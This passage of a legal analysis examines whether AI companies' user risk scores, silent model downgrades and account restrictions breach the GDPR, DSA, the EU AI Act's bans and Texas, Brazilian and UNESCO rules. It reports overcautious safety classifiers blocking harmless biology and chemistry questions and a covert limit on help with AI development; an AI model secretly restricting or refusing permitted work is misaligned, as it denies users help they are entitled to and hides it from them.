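A company whose risk scores are lawful under both tests of the ban can still break other EU laws. FPF points out that scoring below the ban's high threshold must still comply with the GDPR. These other laws may help the microbiologist more than the ban does, because courts have already applied some of them to scores and account closures.

### What the GDPR requires of a risk score

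The GDPR requires a company to have at least one of six legal grounds for using personal data. One is a legal obligation, and the largest developers could cite Article 55 of the AI Act. But Article 55 lets them choose their methods, so a regulator may doubt that it makes any particular score necessary. The contract with the user is also an uncertain ground, because an assistant can answer questions without estimating whether the user is dangerous.

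Most companies would therefore probably rely on legitimate interests, whether their own or those of others, such as the potential victims of an attack. This ground allows a company to use data as far as necessary, unless the user's interests or rights outweigh the purpose. The user can object for reasons specific to her situation, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. The microbiologist has an obvious reason to object, since the company has mistaken her job for a warning sign.

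The company must also collect data for a stated purpose, use no more than it needs, keep the data accurate and delete them when it no longer needs them. Anthropic's retention periods in 2025 allowed it to keep a classifier score five years longer than the conversation the score was based on, which is hard to reconcile with the last two duties. The GDPR also requires the company to demonstrate that it complies.

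Stricter rules protect sensitive data, including data on health, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation. A company may not use such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Legitimate interests are not an exception. This would probably decide the case of the student who gets less help with chemistry because she once asked about her antidepressants. Whether or not health and education are separate contexts, the company may not include her illness in a risk score without her explicit consent or a law that allows it. A company also needs an exception to keep a note about a suicidal user, which makes some protective measures harder.

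Under Article 10 of the GDPR, a private company may use data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority or where EU or national law authorises the use and provides safeguards. A label such as "suspected of preparing a terrorist attack" might count as such data, but a note that someone asked about viral proteins does not. Shared exclusion lists are most likely to fall under this rule if they record what crime a company thinks someone was planning.

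### When the score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR applies when a company makes a decision about a person solely by automated means, and the decision has legal effects or affects the person "similarly significantly". The Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted it in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it erase some of the data. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

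In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU rejected that last argument. Banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low, so calculating the score was already a decision under Article 22. Otherwise neither company would have owed the woman an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score.

If one AI company supplied risk scores to others that nearly always rejected people with bad scores, it couldn't escape Article 22 by saying that the others made the decision. The judgment may also matter inside a single company whose reviewers almost always follow the software, although the Court dealt only with scores passed between organisations.

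The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. The company could therefore be breaking it while the microbiologist still believed that the model had got worse. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let her obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must itself contain suitable safeguards.

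An AI company can use the GDPR's exception for automated decisions authorised by law only if a law authorises those decisions. A recital mentions laws that allow them to ensure "the security and reliability of a service", but Article 55 of the AI Act contains neither an authorisation nor safeguards for users. The contract exception is weak if the company could have a person review the flagged accounts. Consent, the remaining exception, is unlikely to be valid if people have no real choice about giving it.

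### Uber and Ola drivers

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on how the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola used software to manage their drivers. One of the Uber cases resembles account-level enforcement by an AI company. *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently closed for alleged fraud. Software checked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision. Their instructions required them to consider facts beyond the software's findings. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) gives the example of a driver who cancels several rides in a short time, which Uber treated as a possible sign of "cancellation fraud".

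Although two employees were involved, the court found that three of the four decisions had been solely automated. Uber hadn't explained what its staff contributed, and the court saw no evidence that they had asked these drivers for their side. According to Biber, the court thought the human involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The fourth driver's case failed because Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account.

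The Ola drivers wanted information about several automated processes, including a "fraud probability score". According to Biber, the court also treated the calculation of these scores as automated decision-making. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary reports that Ola had to give the drivers access to their data and enough information to understand a decision or challenge it. Uber was slow to comply with the ruling against it. In October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

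A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation*, call it the second-highest GDPR fine ever. The authority found that Uber's software had temporarily suspended drivers suspected of fraud and permanently removed others for low customer ratings. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and says the suspensions were usually brief, according to a report on Euronext.

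The fine suggests that even a temporary suspension by an AI company can be unlawful. Suspending an account for a few days while a person reads the conversations may well be proportionate under the social scoring ban. But if software imposes the suspension by itself and the user depends on the account for her income, the company may have broken Article 22 before the review begins.

### Is losing an AI account a significant effect?

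Drivers lose their income when Uber closes their accounts, but most people who lose access to a chatbot don't. A single refused answer is clearly less serious than the GDPR's examples of significant decisions, which are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement.

Permanently closing a paid account is different because it ends a contract. The Amsterdam court found that Uber's decisions had legal consequences because they ended the drivers' agreements. On that reasoning, an AI company's decision to terminate a subscription also has a legal effect, however little the subscription costs. In another case before the Court of Justice, a woman was refused a phone contract worth only €10 a month because of an automated credit check. Nobody asked the Court whether that refusal was significant, but the Court applied the rules on automated decisions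 without suggesting that the sum was too small.

The microbiologist still has her account, so she would have to show that the weaker model affects her about as seriously as a legal effect would. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities list factors to consider, including how long an effect lasts and whether it excludes people. A week of vaguer answers is unlikely to be enough, but several months of worse help with her research might be, especially if her employer expects her to use the assistant. The company would reply that she can switch to a competitor, which is a good answer unless its competitors use similar detectors or consult the same exclusion list.

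No court has decided whether Article 22 applies to restrictions on AI accounts. It probably covers permanent closure of a paid or professional account, but it may or may not cover a partial restriction. Companies therefore have a good reason to prefer milder restrictions, though these may leave users with fewer rights.

### Has the digital omnibus changed Article 22?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several EU laws. Its version of Article 22 would have let companies rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal weakened a prohibition with limited exceptions.

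Member states seem to have agreed. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text in the Council dropped the changes to Article 22. That draft was not final, and the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* page still listed the measure as a proposal in spring 2026. The omnibus that legislators adopted in July 2026 is a separate law that amends the AI Act. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explains that the EU split off these changes because it urgently needed to extend deadlines due that August.

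### What must the company explain?

Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, had assessed the woman who was refused the phone contract. When she asked how it had reached its result, the agency mentioned certain socio-demographic data that it had weighted equally. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the information she received also showed very good credit standing, although the actual profiling had led to the opposite conclusion.

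The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A complex formula or a description of every step doesn't satisfy this right, because most people wouldn't understand it. The Court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) suggests that a company could tell the person how different data would have changed the result. The person needs to understand the decision well enough to contest it.

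This right to an explanation applies only to decisions covered by Article 22, so the microbiologist may not have it if the effect on her is too small. She can still ask for the personal data the company holds about her, which should include her flag, and the company normally has a month to answer. This makes a secret restriction risky for the company, although something would first have to prompt her to ask.

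### Explaining a decision without exposing the detector

An explanation that reveals a company's thresholds can help an attacker stay below them. An attacker who receives even a vague notice learns that the company has detected him, so he may destroy evidence or move to another service. Banks face the same problem, and anti-money-laundering law generally forbids a bank to tell customers that it has reported them.

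Uber made a similar argument in Amsterdam, saying that drivers could use the information to get around its fraud checks. The court did not accept this as a reason to tell the drivers nothing, and noted that Uber hadn't argued that a complete refusal was necessary and proportionate. The Court of Justice later ruled that a company that considers part of an explanation a trade secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't exempt trade secrets from disclosure as a general rule.

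The Court discussed this procedure for trade secrets and other people's data, but it would also suit biosecurity. EU or national law may also restrict the right to an explanation to protect other people, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. Legislators could therefore allow companies to delay giving a suspected attacker an explanation, but a company can't create this exception in its terms of service.

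Much of what the microbiologist needs would be of little use to an attacker. The company could tell her that it restricted her account because of several conversations about how respiratory viruses infect cells, and that proof of her university post would have changed the decision. An attacker already knows what he asked, and he can't easily obtain a university post. The company should be more careful with details he could use immediately, such as the number of flags that triggers a review or the wording that avoids one.

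### Reasons and complaints under the Digital Services Act

The DSA gives some users a right to reasons even when a person made the decision. Under Article 17, a hosting service that restricts a user because of illegal content or a breach of its terms must give them a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must cover the restriction and its duration, the facts behind it, any use of automation and the ways to challenge it. The duty applies whether the provider suspends an account or only part of a service.

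Article 17 covers more services than Article 23, the rule on repeat offenders, because it applies to any hosting service. A hosting service stores information that users provide, at their request, whether or not it makes that information public. An assistant that saves conversations arguably qualifies, although no court has confirmed this.

A secret move to a weaker model would be hard to defend under Article 17 if the company thought the microbiologist had broken its rules, because it would have withdrawn part of the service without giving her reasons. The company would also struggle to argue that the move isn't a partial suspension, particularly if she had paid for the stronger model. But it might say that she had broken no rule and that it was only being cautious. It might then owe her no statement of reasons, so an innocent user could have a weaker right to reasons than one who had broken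 the rules.

Article 20 adds a free complaint procedure, which must stay open for at least six months after the decision. Qualified staff must supervise it, and the company can't let software alone decide the outcome. Like Article 23, it binds only online platforms, so it probably doesn't cover private conversations. Article 14 applies more widely, including to search engines. Companies must explain in their terms how they restrict users over information those users provide, including any use of algorithms, and must apply the restrictions objectively and proportionately.

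Consumer law could also apply to a secret downgrade. The European Commission notes that scoring customers may breach the EU directive on unfair commercial practices, for example by misleading them. Someone who keeps paying for a strong model without knowing that they now receive a weak one has a plausible complaint. But the directive protects only consumers, so it would help a hobbyist more than a microbiologist who uses the assistant for work.

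### When a risk score predicts a crime

The AI Act's separate ban on predicting crimes, Article 5(1)(d), has the same maximum fine as the social scoring ban. It is aimed mainly at the police, but according to the Commission it can also apply to private companies that have police powers, make such predictions at the request of the police, or are legally required to look for likely offenders.

If the police asked an AI company to search all its users for likely terrorists, the company might therefore come under the ban. A company that checks its customers on its own initiative is less likely to, but it still could if its score predicts who will build a biological weapon. Calling this a score for breaking its usage policy shouldn't matter if the software does the same thing.

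The ban covers only predictions based "solely" on profiling or personality traits. It doesn't apply when AI supports a human assessment that already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. In one of the Commission's examples, the police use AI to help investigate two people they already suspect of planning an armed robbery because the pair took part in online chats about buying weapons. A user who asks how to make a nerve agent and names his intended victims gives a company such facts.

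The microbiologist's questions are also facts that the company can verify in its logs, but nothing links them directly to a crime. The exception also assumes that someone has grounds to suspect a person before using the AI, whereas a company's detector searches millions of accounts to find suspects.

Even when the exception doesn't apply, a system falls outside the ban if something real, substantial and meaningful besides profiling contributes to the assessment. The Commission gives the example of AI that detects suspiciously dangerous behaviour in a crowd, where a person reviews the result before anyone acts. An AI company's system is similar if it looks for signs of actual preparation, such as repeated attempts to get around refusals while seeking a toxin recipe, and a person checks them before restricting the account. It is less similar if it relies on a user's nationality or associates.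 The Commission thinks the ban is likely to cover a police tool that rates children as dangerous because a sibling or friend has a high risk score. A company that treats two accounts as equally dangerous because they share a payment card should therefore find out whether they belong to the same person or just the same family.

### Do account-risk systems count as high-risk?

Most account-risk systems that neither ban covers also fall outside the AI Act's next category, high-risk AI, because Annex III of the Act lists specific uses and access to an AI model isn't one of them. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, allow human oversight, check the quality of their data and test for accuracy. The EU has delayed these duties for Annex III uses until December 2027.

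| Use of the system | Is it on the high-risk list? |
|---|---|
| An AI company restricts its own customers | No listed use fits |
| An employer uses risk flags to evaluate or dismiss staff | Probably, under employment |
| A university uses them to decide whom to admit | Probably, under education |
| The police, or a company acting for them, assess whether someone will offend | Yes, unless the system is banned |
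| A company compares a selfie with a passport to confirm a user's identity | No, the list excludes such checks |

The list's section on essential services covers only two kinds of private service: credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. The Commission can add uses that pose similar risks, and it might do so if people come to need AI models as much as they need credit. An employer that uses an AI company's flags to judge staff could also take on a provider's duties, because it would have changed the system's purpose.

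The AI Act treats predictions of crime differently depending on who makes them. When the police use AI to estimate whether someone will commit a crime, trained staff must be able to understand the result, question it and stop the system. An AI company that makes a similar estimate about a customer for its own purposes has none of these duties. The customer also has no right to an explanation under Article 86, which covers only decisions based on high-risk systems.

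The GDPR fills much of this gap. It requires a company to assess the impact in advance if it systematically profiles people and bases significant decisions on the results. One of its recitals calls for sound statistical methods and measures to reduce errors. Regulators also enforce the GDPR, including against Uber.

But many of the strongest protections in these laws apply only under certain conditions. Article 22 applies only to decisions with a significant effect, Article 17 of the DSA applies only to restrictions based on illegal content or a breach of the terms, and the high-risk duties cover only listed uses. A secret, partial restriction on someone who has broken no rule, which is roughly the microbiologist's situation, could fall outside all three. The GDPR's general rules would still apply, including her rights to see her data and to object, but she can use those rights only if she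 suspects that something has happened.

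## Do laws outside the EU ban social scoring by AI companies?

The microbiologist can use the EU's ban against an AI company because she works in Europe. Texas also bans social scoring, but only by government bodies, so a colleague there couldn't use the Texas ban against the company. Brazil's pending AI bill has the same limit. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, also wants companies to avoid social scoring, but it can't force them to.

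### UNESCO's recommendation

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) says that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". All 193 member states adopted it in November 2021, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. That was almost three years before the AI Act became law.

The recommendation covers social scoring even when nobody is treated worse as a result, so as written it is stricter than the EU ban, which allows scores that pass both tests. But member states apply it voluntarily, and it offers companies only ethical guidance. It also doesn't define social scoring, so a company can say that its risk flags aren't social scores, and nobody has the authority to overrule it.

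Its section on transparency would be more useful to the microbiologist, if it were binding. UNESCO wants people to know when an AI system has informed a decision, to be able to see the reasons for decisions that affect their rights, and to be able to put their case to a staff member who can correct the result. It accepts that transparency may have to be balanced against safety and security, and an AI company would use that argument to justify keeping its thresholds secret.

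### The Texas law

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Its section on social scoring uses much of the EU's wording, including versions of both tests, but applies only to a "governmental entity". The *Business and Commerce Code* (Texas Legislature, 2025) defines this as an administrative unit of the state or of its local governments, but not a public university or a hospital district.

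This rule therefore doesn't stop an AI company in Austin from giving a user a weaker model because of her record. A state agency might break it by using the company's risk flags to refuse her an unrelated permit. The rule wouldn't apply if she worked at a public university and the university scored her.

Texas's definition of a score also differs from the EU's. Like the EU ban, the original Texas bill covered evaluation "over a certain period of time", but the final law dropped this phrase, so a Texas agency could break the rule with a single evaluation. But the rule applies only if the agency intends to assign a social score or a "similar categorical estimation or valuation". An agency might reply that it only meant to estimate the risk of fraud, though the wording about similar estimations weakens this defence.

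Texas forbids such scoring if it results, or may result, in any of three outcomes. Two are close to the EU's tests, and the third is the infringement of any right under the US or Texas constitution or under state or federal law. The Texas version of the disproportionality test also compares the treatment with the person's characteristics, whereas the EU test mentions only behaviour. In principle, this helps people who have done nothing wrong, but a court would still have to decide how to judge the gravity of a characteristic such as being a microbiologist.

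The penalties are much smaller than in the EU. The fine is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the offender could have corrected and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that can't be corrected. The state's attorney general must give 60 days' notice before suing, and can't sue if the offender fixes the problem in that time. People can complain to the attorney general online but can't bring their own lawsuits under the Act.

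Another section, which does bind companies, bans developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group, including on grounds of race, religion or national origin. A company that deliberately gave people of Iranian origin higher risk scores could break this rule if a separate state or federal law forbade the discrimination. But the attorney general would need to prove intent, and under the Act, worse results for one group aren't enough by themselves to prove it.

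### Brazil's bill

Brazil's Senate approved a general AI bill, PL 2338/2023, on 10 December 2024, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). The bill has been in the Chamber of Deputies since then. In June 2026 the Chamber's president ruled out an immediate vote because the rapporteur was still drafting his text, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). The vote was then postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October the Chamber was still discussing the bill, along with 37 related proposals, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The bill's wording may therefore still change.

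Article 13 of Brazil's bill, reproduced in Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), would forbid public authorities to rank people by their social behaviour or personality through "universal scoring" when the score governs access to goods, services or public policies in an illegitimate or disproportionate way. "Universal" presumably means one general score that follows people through many areas of life, which is the popular image of China's Social Credit System. The EU's legislators dropped the limits to public authorities and general-purpose scores, but Brazil's bill has both. Its ban would therefore not cover an AI company's misuse score, because the company is not a public authority and the score is not general-purpose.

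Even the bill's critics have not asked for a stricter ban on social scoring. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, an alliance of more than 50 Brazilian civil-society organisations, published its own version of Article 13, which would tighten several other bans but leave this one unchanged.

A different clause of the same article could affect AI companies far more, because it would ban AI systems intended to evaluate people's personality traits, characteristics or past behaviour, "criminal or not", to assess the risk that they will commit crimes or other offences. The clause isn't limited to public authorities. It also lacks the word "solely", which in the EU's ban on crime prediction allows for systems that rely on more than profiling. If an AI company scored users in São Paulo by how likely they were to build a biological weapon, its system would come close to fitting the clause's literal wording.

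That literal reading may be too broad, since it would also cover a bank's fraud detector. The bill classes profiling by administrative authorities to predict offences as high-risk, which would make it lawful under conditions. It would be strange to let officials do this while forbidding a company to look for bioterrorists among its own customers. The coalition would remove this inconsistency by banning the officials' systems as well. It also wants the clause to cover any system that makes such assessments, whatever its developer intended, because intent is hard to prove.

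Article 13 would also require developers to take measures against the use of their systems for any of the banned purposes, such as producing child sexual abuse material. A company might have to monitor its users to comply. If it then rated them by how likely they were to commit such a crime, it could breach the same article.

| | Whom it binds | What counts as a score | What treatment triggers it |
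|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban | Public bodies and companies | Evaluation or classification over time by social behaviour or personal characteristics | Worse treatment in an unrelated context, or unjustified or disproportionate treatment |
| UNESCO's recommendation | Nobody, but it offers guidance to states and companies | Not defined | None needed |
| Texas law | State and local government bodies | Evaluation or classification intended to produce a social score or something similar | Versions of the EU's two tests, or the infringement of a legal right |
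| Brazil's bill, on social scoring | Public authorities | Universal scoring by social behaviour or personality | Illegitimate or disproportionate effects on access to goods, services and public policies |
| Brazil's bill, on predicting crime | Anyone | Assessing the risk of offences from traits or past behaviour | None needed |

### When the EU ban reaches a foreign company

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how far Article 2 of the AI Act extends beyond the EU. The Act covers providers that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are established. It also covers affected people in the EU and systems whose output is used there. A company that deploys a system from an office in the EU is covered in any case.

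These rules suit a product better than an internal risk system, which a company doesn't sell. A company whose software runs in Virginia and whose reviewers work in San Francisco could argue that nobody uses its risk score in the EU. This argument is weak if the score automatically changes the answers that someone in Lisbon receives, because the company is then using it to run a service in Portugal. Accepting the argument would also let any company avoid the ban by moving its reviewers abroad. The argument is slightly stronger if the score only determines which conversations American staff read first, though the users would still be in the EU.

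The EU ban protects people based on where they are, not their citizenship. An American student in Berlin can rely on it, but a German engineer who lives in Houston and uses the service there probably can't.

### One risk system for the whole world

A large AI company will usually want a single system for detecting misuse, because attackers work across borders. The EU ban doesn't necessarily prevent this. If Genicot is right that a score becomes illegal because of how it is used, the company could run the same detector everywhere and change only what happens to flagged users in the EU. For example, it might automatically restrict a flagged account in Texas but ask a flagged user in Portugal about her work first.

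This division would be hard to maintain. People travel, hide their location or use the model through another firm's app. Suppose a company repeatedly flags a toxicologist in Houston over two years and permanently restricts her account, and she then takes a job in Dublin. The company is now treating someone in the EU worse because of her score, and the ban doesn't exempt data collected elsewhere. The company would have to review the restriction when she moved, but it might not know that she had moved.

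Milder treatment in the EU would also give attackers elsewhere a reason to pretend to be European. The company might then prefer to follow the EU's limits worldwide, especially since the maximum fine depends on its worldwide turnover. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this kind of influence the "Brussels effect". Worldwide limits would help the toxicologist even if she stayed in Houston. But a company that thought the EU's limits made its system less safe could instead delay releasing its strongest models in Europe, as companies have sometimes done with other products.

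### American pressure to identify foreign customers

The EU limits how companies may use information about their users, while the United States is considering rules that would make companies collect more of it. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report foreigners who train certain powerful AI models. The proposal resembles a scheme Egan and Heim suggested a few months earlier.

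Congress is considering a different measure, the Remote Access Security Act. The US restricts exports of advanced AI chips, but someone abroad can rent them over the internet. The Commerce Department doesn't treat cloud services as exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let the department regulate remote access to the chips, issue licences for it and punish violations.

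The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version the month before, according to *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from McCormick's office. The bill then went to the Senate's banking committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. It had not become law by late June, when the advocacy group FDD Action was still urging its passage in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

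The House bill defines remote access as access by a "foreign person" through a network from somewhere other than where the item is located, according to an official summary on CongressDocket. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains that the government could impose controls only after finding that the use of an item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The bill would therefore allow the government to regulate remote access without immediately requiring companies to check passports. But a cloud company can't apply a licence rule for foreigners without knowing which customers are foreign, so identity checks would probably follow.

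It is less clear whether the bill could affect people who only use a chatbot. The House version covers software and technology as well as chips, and an AI model is software. The Senate version focuses on cloud infrastructure, and *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a paper by the think tank IAPS, calls even that definition too narrow. However, the government may not need the bill to restrict access to a model, since it already ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to exclude foreign nationals from two of its models.

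### Can a company be caught between the two?

Suppose the US government orders an AI company to let only Americans use its strongest model, so the company checks the passports of its users in Paris and cuts off everyone who isn't American. This would probably not be social scoring, because a fixed rule about citizenship isn't an AI system and checking a passport once doesn't evaluate anyone over time.

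Other EU laws could still restrict the company. The GDPR lets companies use personal data to meet a legal obligation, but the obligation has to come from EU or national law, so an American order doesn't count. The company would need another ground, such as its legitimate interest in avoiding punishment in the US. The EU's 2018 regulation on geo-blocking also limits when traders can treat customers in the EU differently because of their nationality. A company that served Americans in Paris but not their French neighbours might have to defend itself under that law.

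The company is at greater risk of breaking the social scoring ban if it guesses users' nationality. To avoid asking millions of people for passports, it might use AI to infer nationality from several months of conversations, payments and login times. It would then be classifying people over time by an inferred characteristic and treating them worse as a result. Someone who writes in Chinese and pays with a foreign card could lose access despite being American. The company could argue that obeying its own government is a legitimate aim, but it would have to explain why it relied on a guess when it could have asked for a document.

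The order itself would cause less difficulty in Texas, which forbids only discrimination that is already unlawful. A company obeying a valid federal order could argue that its conduct was lawful. US law also often distinguishes citizenship from national origin, which concerns where someone's family comes from. UNESCO urges its member states to promote access to AI regardless of national origin, but this wouldn't release a company from an American order.

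So the United States could require a company to exclude people by nationality, and the company could face legal risk in the EU for doing so, though mostly under laws other than the social scoring ban. Anthropic avoided having to treat its users differently when it switched off both models for everyone in June.

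## Which safety measures would pass, and which would not?

The EU's ban is the only social scoring rule now in force that binds private AI companies, so a company with European users needs to know which safety measures the ban allows. No court or regulator has ruled on any of the eight measures in the table, so the answers are reasoned assessments, and a court could disagree with them.

Whether a measure would pass depends on four questions. Does the company use AI to evaluate or classify a person over time? Do its data come from a context related to the danger it wants to prevent? Is the treatment justified and proportionate to what the person did? Could the company show all this to a regulator? If the answer to the first question is no, the ban doesn't cover the measure. "Arguable" means a good lawyer could defend either side.

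| Measure | Answer | Decisive fact | Smallest change that would alter the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refusing one dangerous request | Outside the ban | The company judges the request and keeps no record of the person | Counting refusals and restricting the account once they add up: arguable |
| 2. ID and professional checks for a cyber-capable model, with ordinary access left open | Probably outside | The company checks documents once and predicts nothing | Rejecting applicants because of a risk score built from their past conversations: arguable |
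| 3. Suspension after repeated, explicit requests for help with a weapon | Probably outside | The user did something plainly wrong, and a person confirmed it | Suspending people for dual-use questions: arguable |
| 4. Silently moving the microbiologist to a weaker model | Arguable | The restriction covers everything and has no end, although she did nothing wrong | Limiting only help with pathogens until she explains her work: probably outside |
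| 5. Limiting chemistry help because of conversations about mental health | Probably prohibited | The company relies on an illness, not on anything the user said she would do | Acting only on a stated intention to cause harm: probably outside |
| 6. Restricting users because of a bought trust score based on social media and spending | Probably prohibited | The data have no apparent connection with misuse of AI | Using relevant records from the company's own service: probably outside |
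| 7. Excluding foreign nationals after checking passports | Probably outside | The company applies a fixed rule to a document | Using AI to guess nationality from months of use: arguable |
| 8. A permanent ban from every service, shared across the industry | Probably prohibited | Other companies exclude the person without asking whether the reason is relevant to them | Sharing only confirmed, grave misuse, with reasons, for each company to assess: arguable |

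### The easier cases

A filter that refuses individual requests can fall outside the ban even if it is crude. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the biology classifier for Fable 5, and in the company's tests the new version passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. The old version stopped far more harmless questions, but neither version needed to evaluate the person asking.

Even this case is not entirely clear. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the safety checks on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory. If the memory contains notes from earlier conversations, the company's response to a question today may depend partly on what the user asked last month. That is probably still not a score, but the company could no longer say it had looked only at the request.

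The second measure resembles the programme that OpenAI launched with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). When GPT-5.5 was the default model, unapproved users, including those who failed the check, could still use it to review code for security, model threats and patch flaws. The measure is only "probably outside" because companies may add undisclosed trust signals to the documents. A company that won't explain its rejections may also struggle to prove to a regulator that no behavioural score influenced them.

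In the third case, the company does evaluate someone over time. Suppose a man asks on four evenings how to make a nerve agent and rewords the question after each refusal. His requests directly concern the danger, they are grave, and the company can show them to a regulator. The company still needs a person to read them, because he might be a novelist or a safety tester.

The sixth case is close to one of the European Commission's examples of prohibited scoring, in which a government rates citizens by their social interactions, online activities, purchases and punctuality in paying bills. People with low scores have trouble travelling, renting a flat or finding work. An AI company that bought a similar score would probably do less harm with it, but mild treatment is no defence for a company that fails the unrelated-context test.

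### Case 4: the microbiologist's weaker model

The microbiologist's questions were relevant to the danger, so her case depends on whether her treatment was proportionate. She has the better argument, because she broke no rule and the restriction covers everything she does.

The company's best reply is that she lost very little, since she still has an assistant and can pay for another one. A court that followed the Commission's narrow approach to Article 5 might hesitate to put a weaker chatbot in the same category as a system that drove families into debt, so the answer is "arguable" rather than "probably prohibited". The reply would be much less convincing if the company had closed her account on the same evidence.

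The ban doesn't mention secrecy, and a company could probably hide a restriction from a confirmed attacker without breaking it. But secrecy matters because a mistake that the microbiologist could have corrected in a day can last for years if the restriction is hidden. People also resent it. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that when Anthropic secretly limited help with AI development, critics felt this broke a basic expectation that a tool either does what it is asked or tells the user it won't.

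OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 handle the same suspicion more openly. If an account sends many requests that OpenAI's systems flag as risky in biology or cybersecurity, the company may run additional checks on every request from that account, whatever the subject. The user sees a message that the checks can take extra time. OpenAI may offer her a faster, less capable model but doesn't switch her to it silently. The checks stop after a period without enough risky activity, and OpenAI says the message doesn't by itself mean she has broken a rule.

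This measure is probably outside the ban, because the user mostly loses time. It would still treat the microbiologist worse than it should. New activity that looks risky can extend the temporary checks, so they may never end if she asks about viruses every working day. Marking a response as wrong doesn't remove the checks, although she can write to OpenAI's support staff.

Anthropic's visible fallback also switches the user to a weaker model, as the invented company does, but in a much more limited way. When Opus 5.5 passes a virology question to Opus 5, the user sees a notice and a label on the answer. The weaker model stays selected for the rest of that conversation, but she can switch back at any time or turn automatic switching off. Her next conversation starts afresh. The risk under the ban would grow if Anthropic kept a record of these fallbacks and counted them against her, particularly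 since text she didn't write, such as a paper she uploaded or a web page the model found, can trigger one.

### Case 5: chemistry help and mental health

Suppose a company discovers that users who have discussed depression are twice as likely as other users to seek dangerous chemicals. If the rate among other users is one in 100,000, the rate among these users is two in 100,000, so even a statistically real pattern is almost useless for predicting what a particular user will do. If the company limits chemistry help for everyone who has discussed depression, it restricts 99,998 harmless people for every two it is worried about.

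The company might answer that it is protecting these users rather than penalising them. That is a legitimate aim, but a student who gets less help than her classmates is still treated less favourably. The restriction could also endanger her. If she asks whether her antidepressant is safe to take with a cough medicine, and the system refuses because the question involves chemistry, she may take both.

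The ban doesn't stop the company from using what it knows about her illness to help her. According to the Commission, the ban doesn't cover an AI system that collects health data from various sources to diagnose patients, because the data are relevant and the patients typically don't suffer unjustified treatment as a result. An assistant could likewise remember that she takes the antidepressant and warn her about the cough medicine.

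The answer changes when the user has said what she intends to do, for example if she writes that she wants to die and later asks which cleaning products produce toxic gas. The company can then withhold the dangerous details and direct her to people who can help. Mental health experts advised OpenAI on when to write its safety summaries and how long the model should use them. In the company's tests, users had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the summaries. This suggests that a company can respond to a crisis without making the rest of the service worse.

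If a chemistry student once talked about suicidal thoughts, that conversation might still justify care when she asks about lethal doses, but not a refusal to help her balance an equation. The response also has to suit the danger. OpenAI has said that it may report an imminent threat to other people but doesn't refer self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private.

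Whatever a court decided about the ban, the GDPR's limits on using health data would still apply.

### Case 7: exclusion by nationality

A company that excludes everyone of certain nationalities probably isn't scoring them, even if it uses AI to compare a selfie with a passport photograph. Other laws, such as the geo-blocking regulation, are more likely to prohibit the exclusion.

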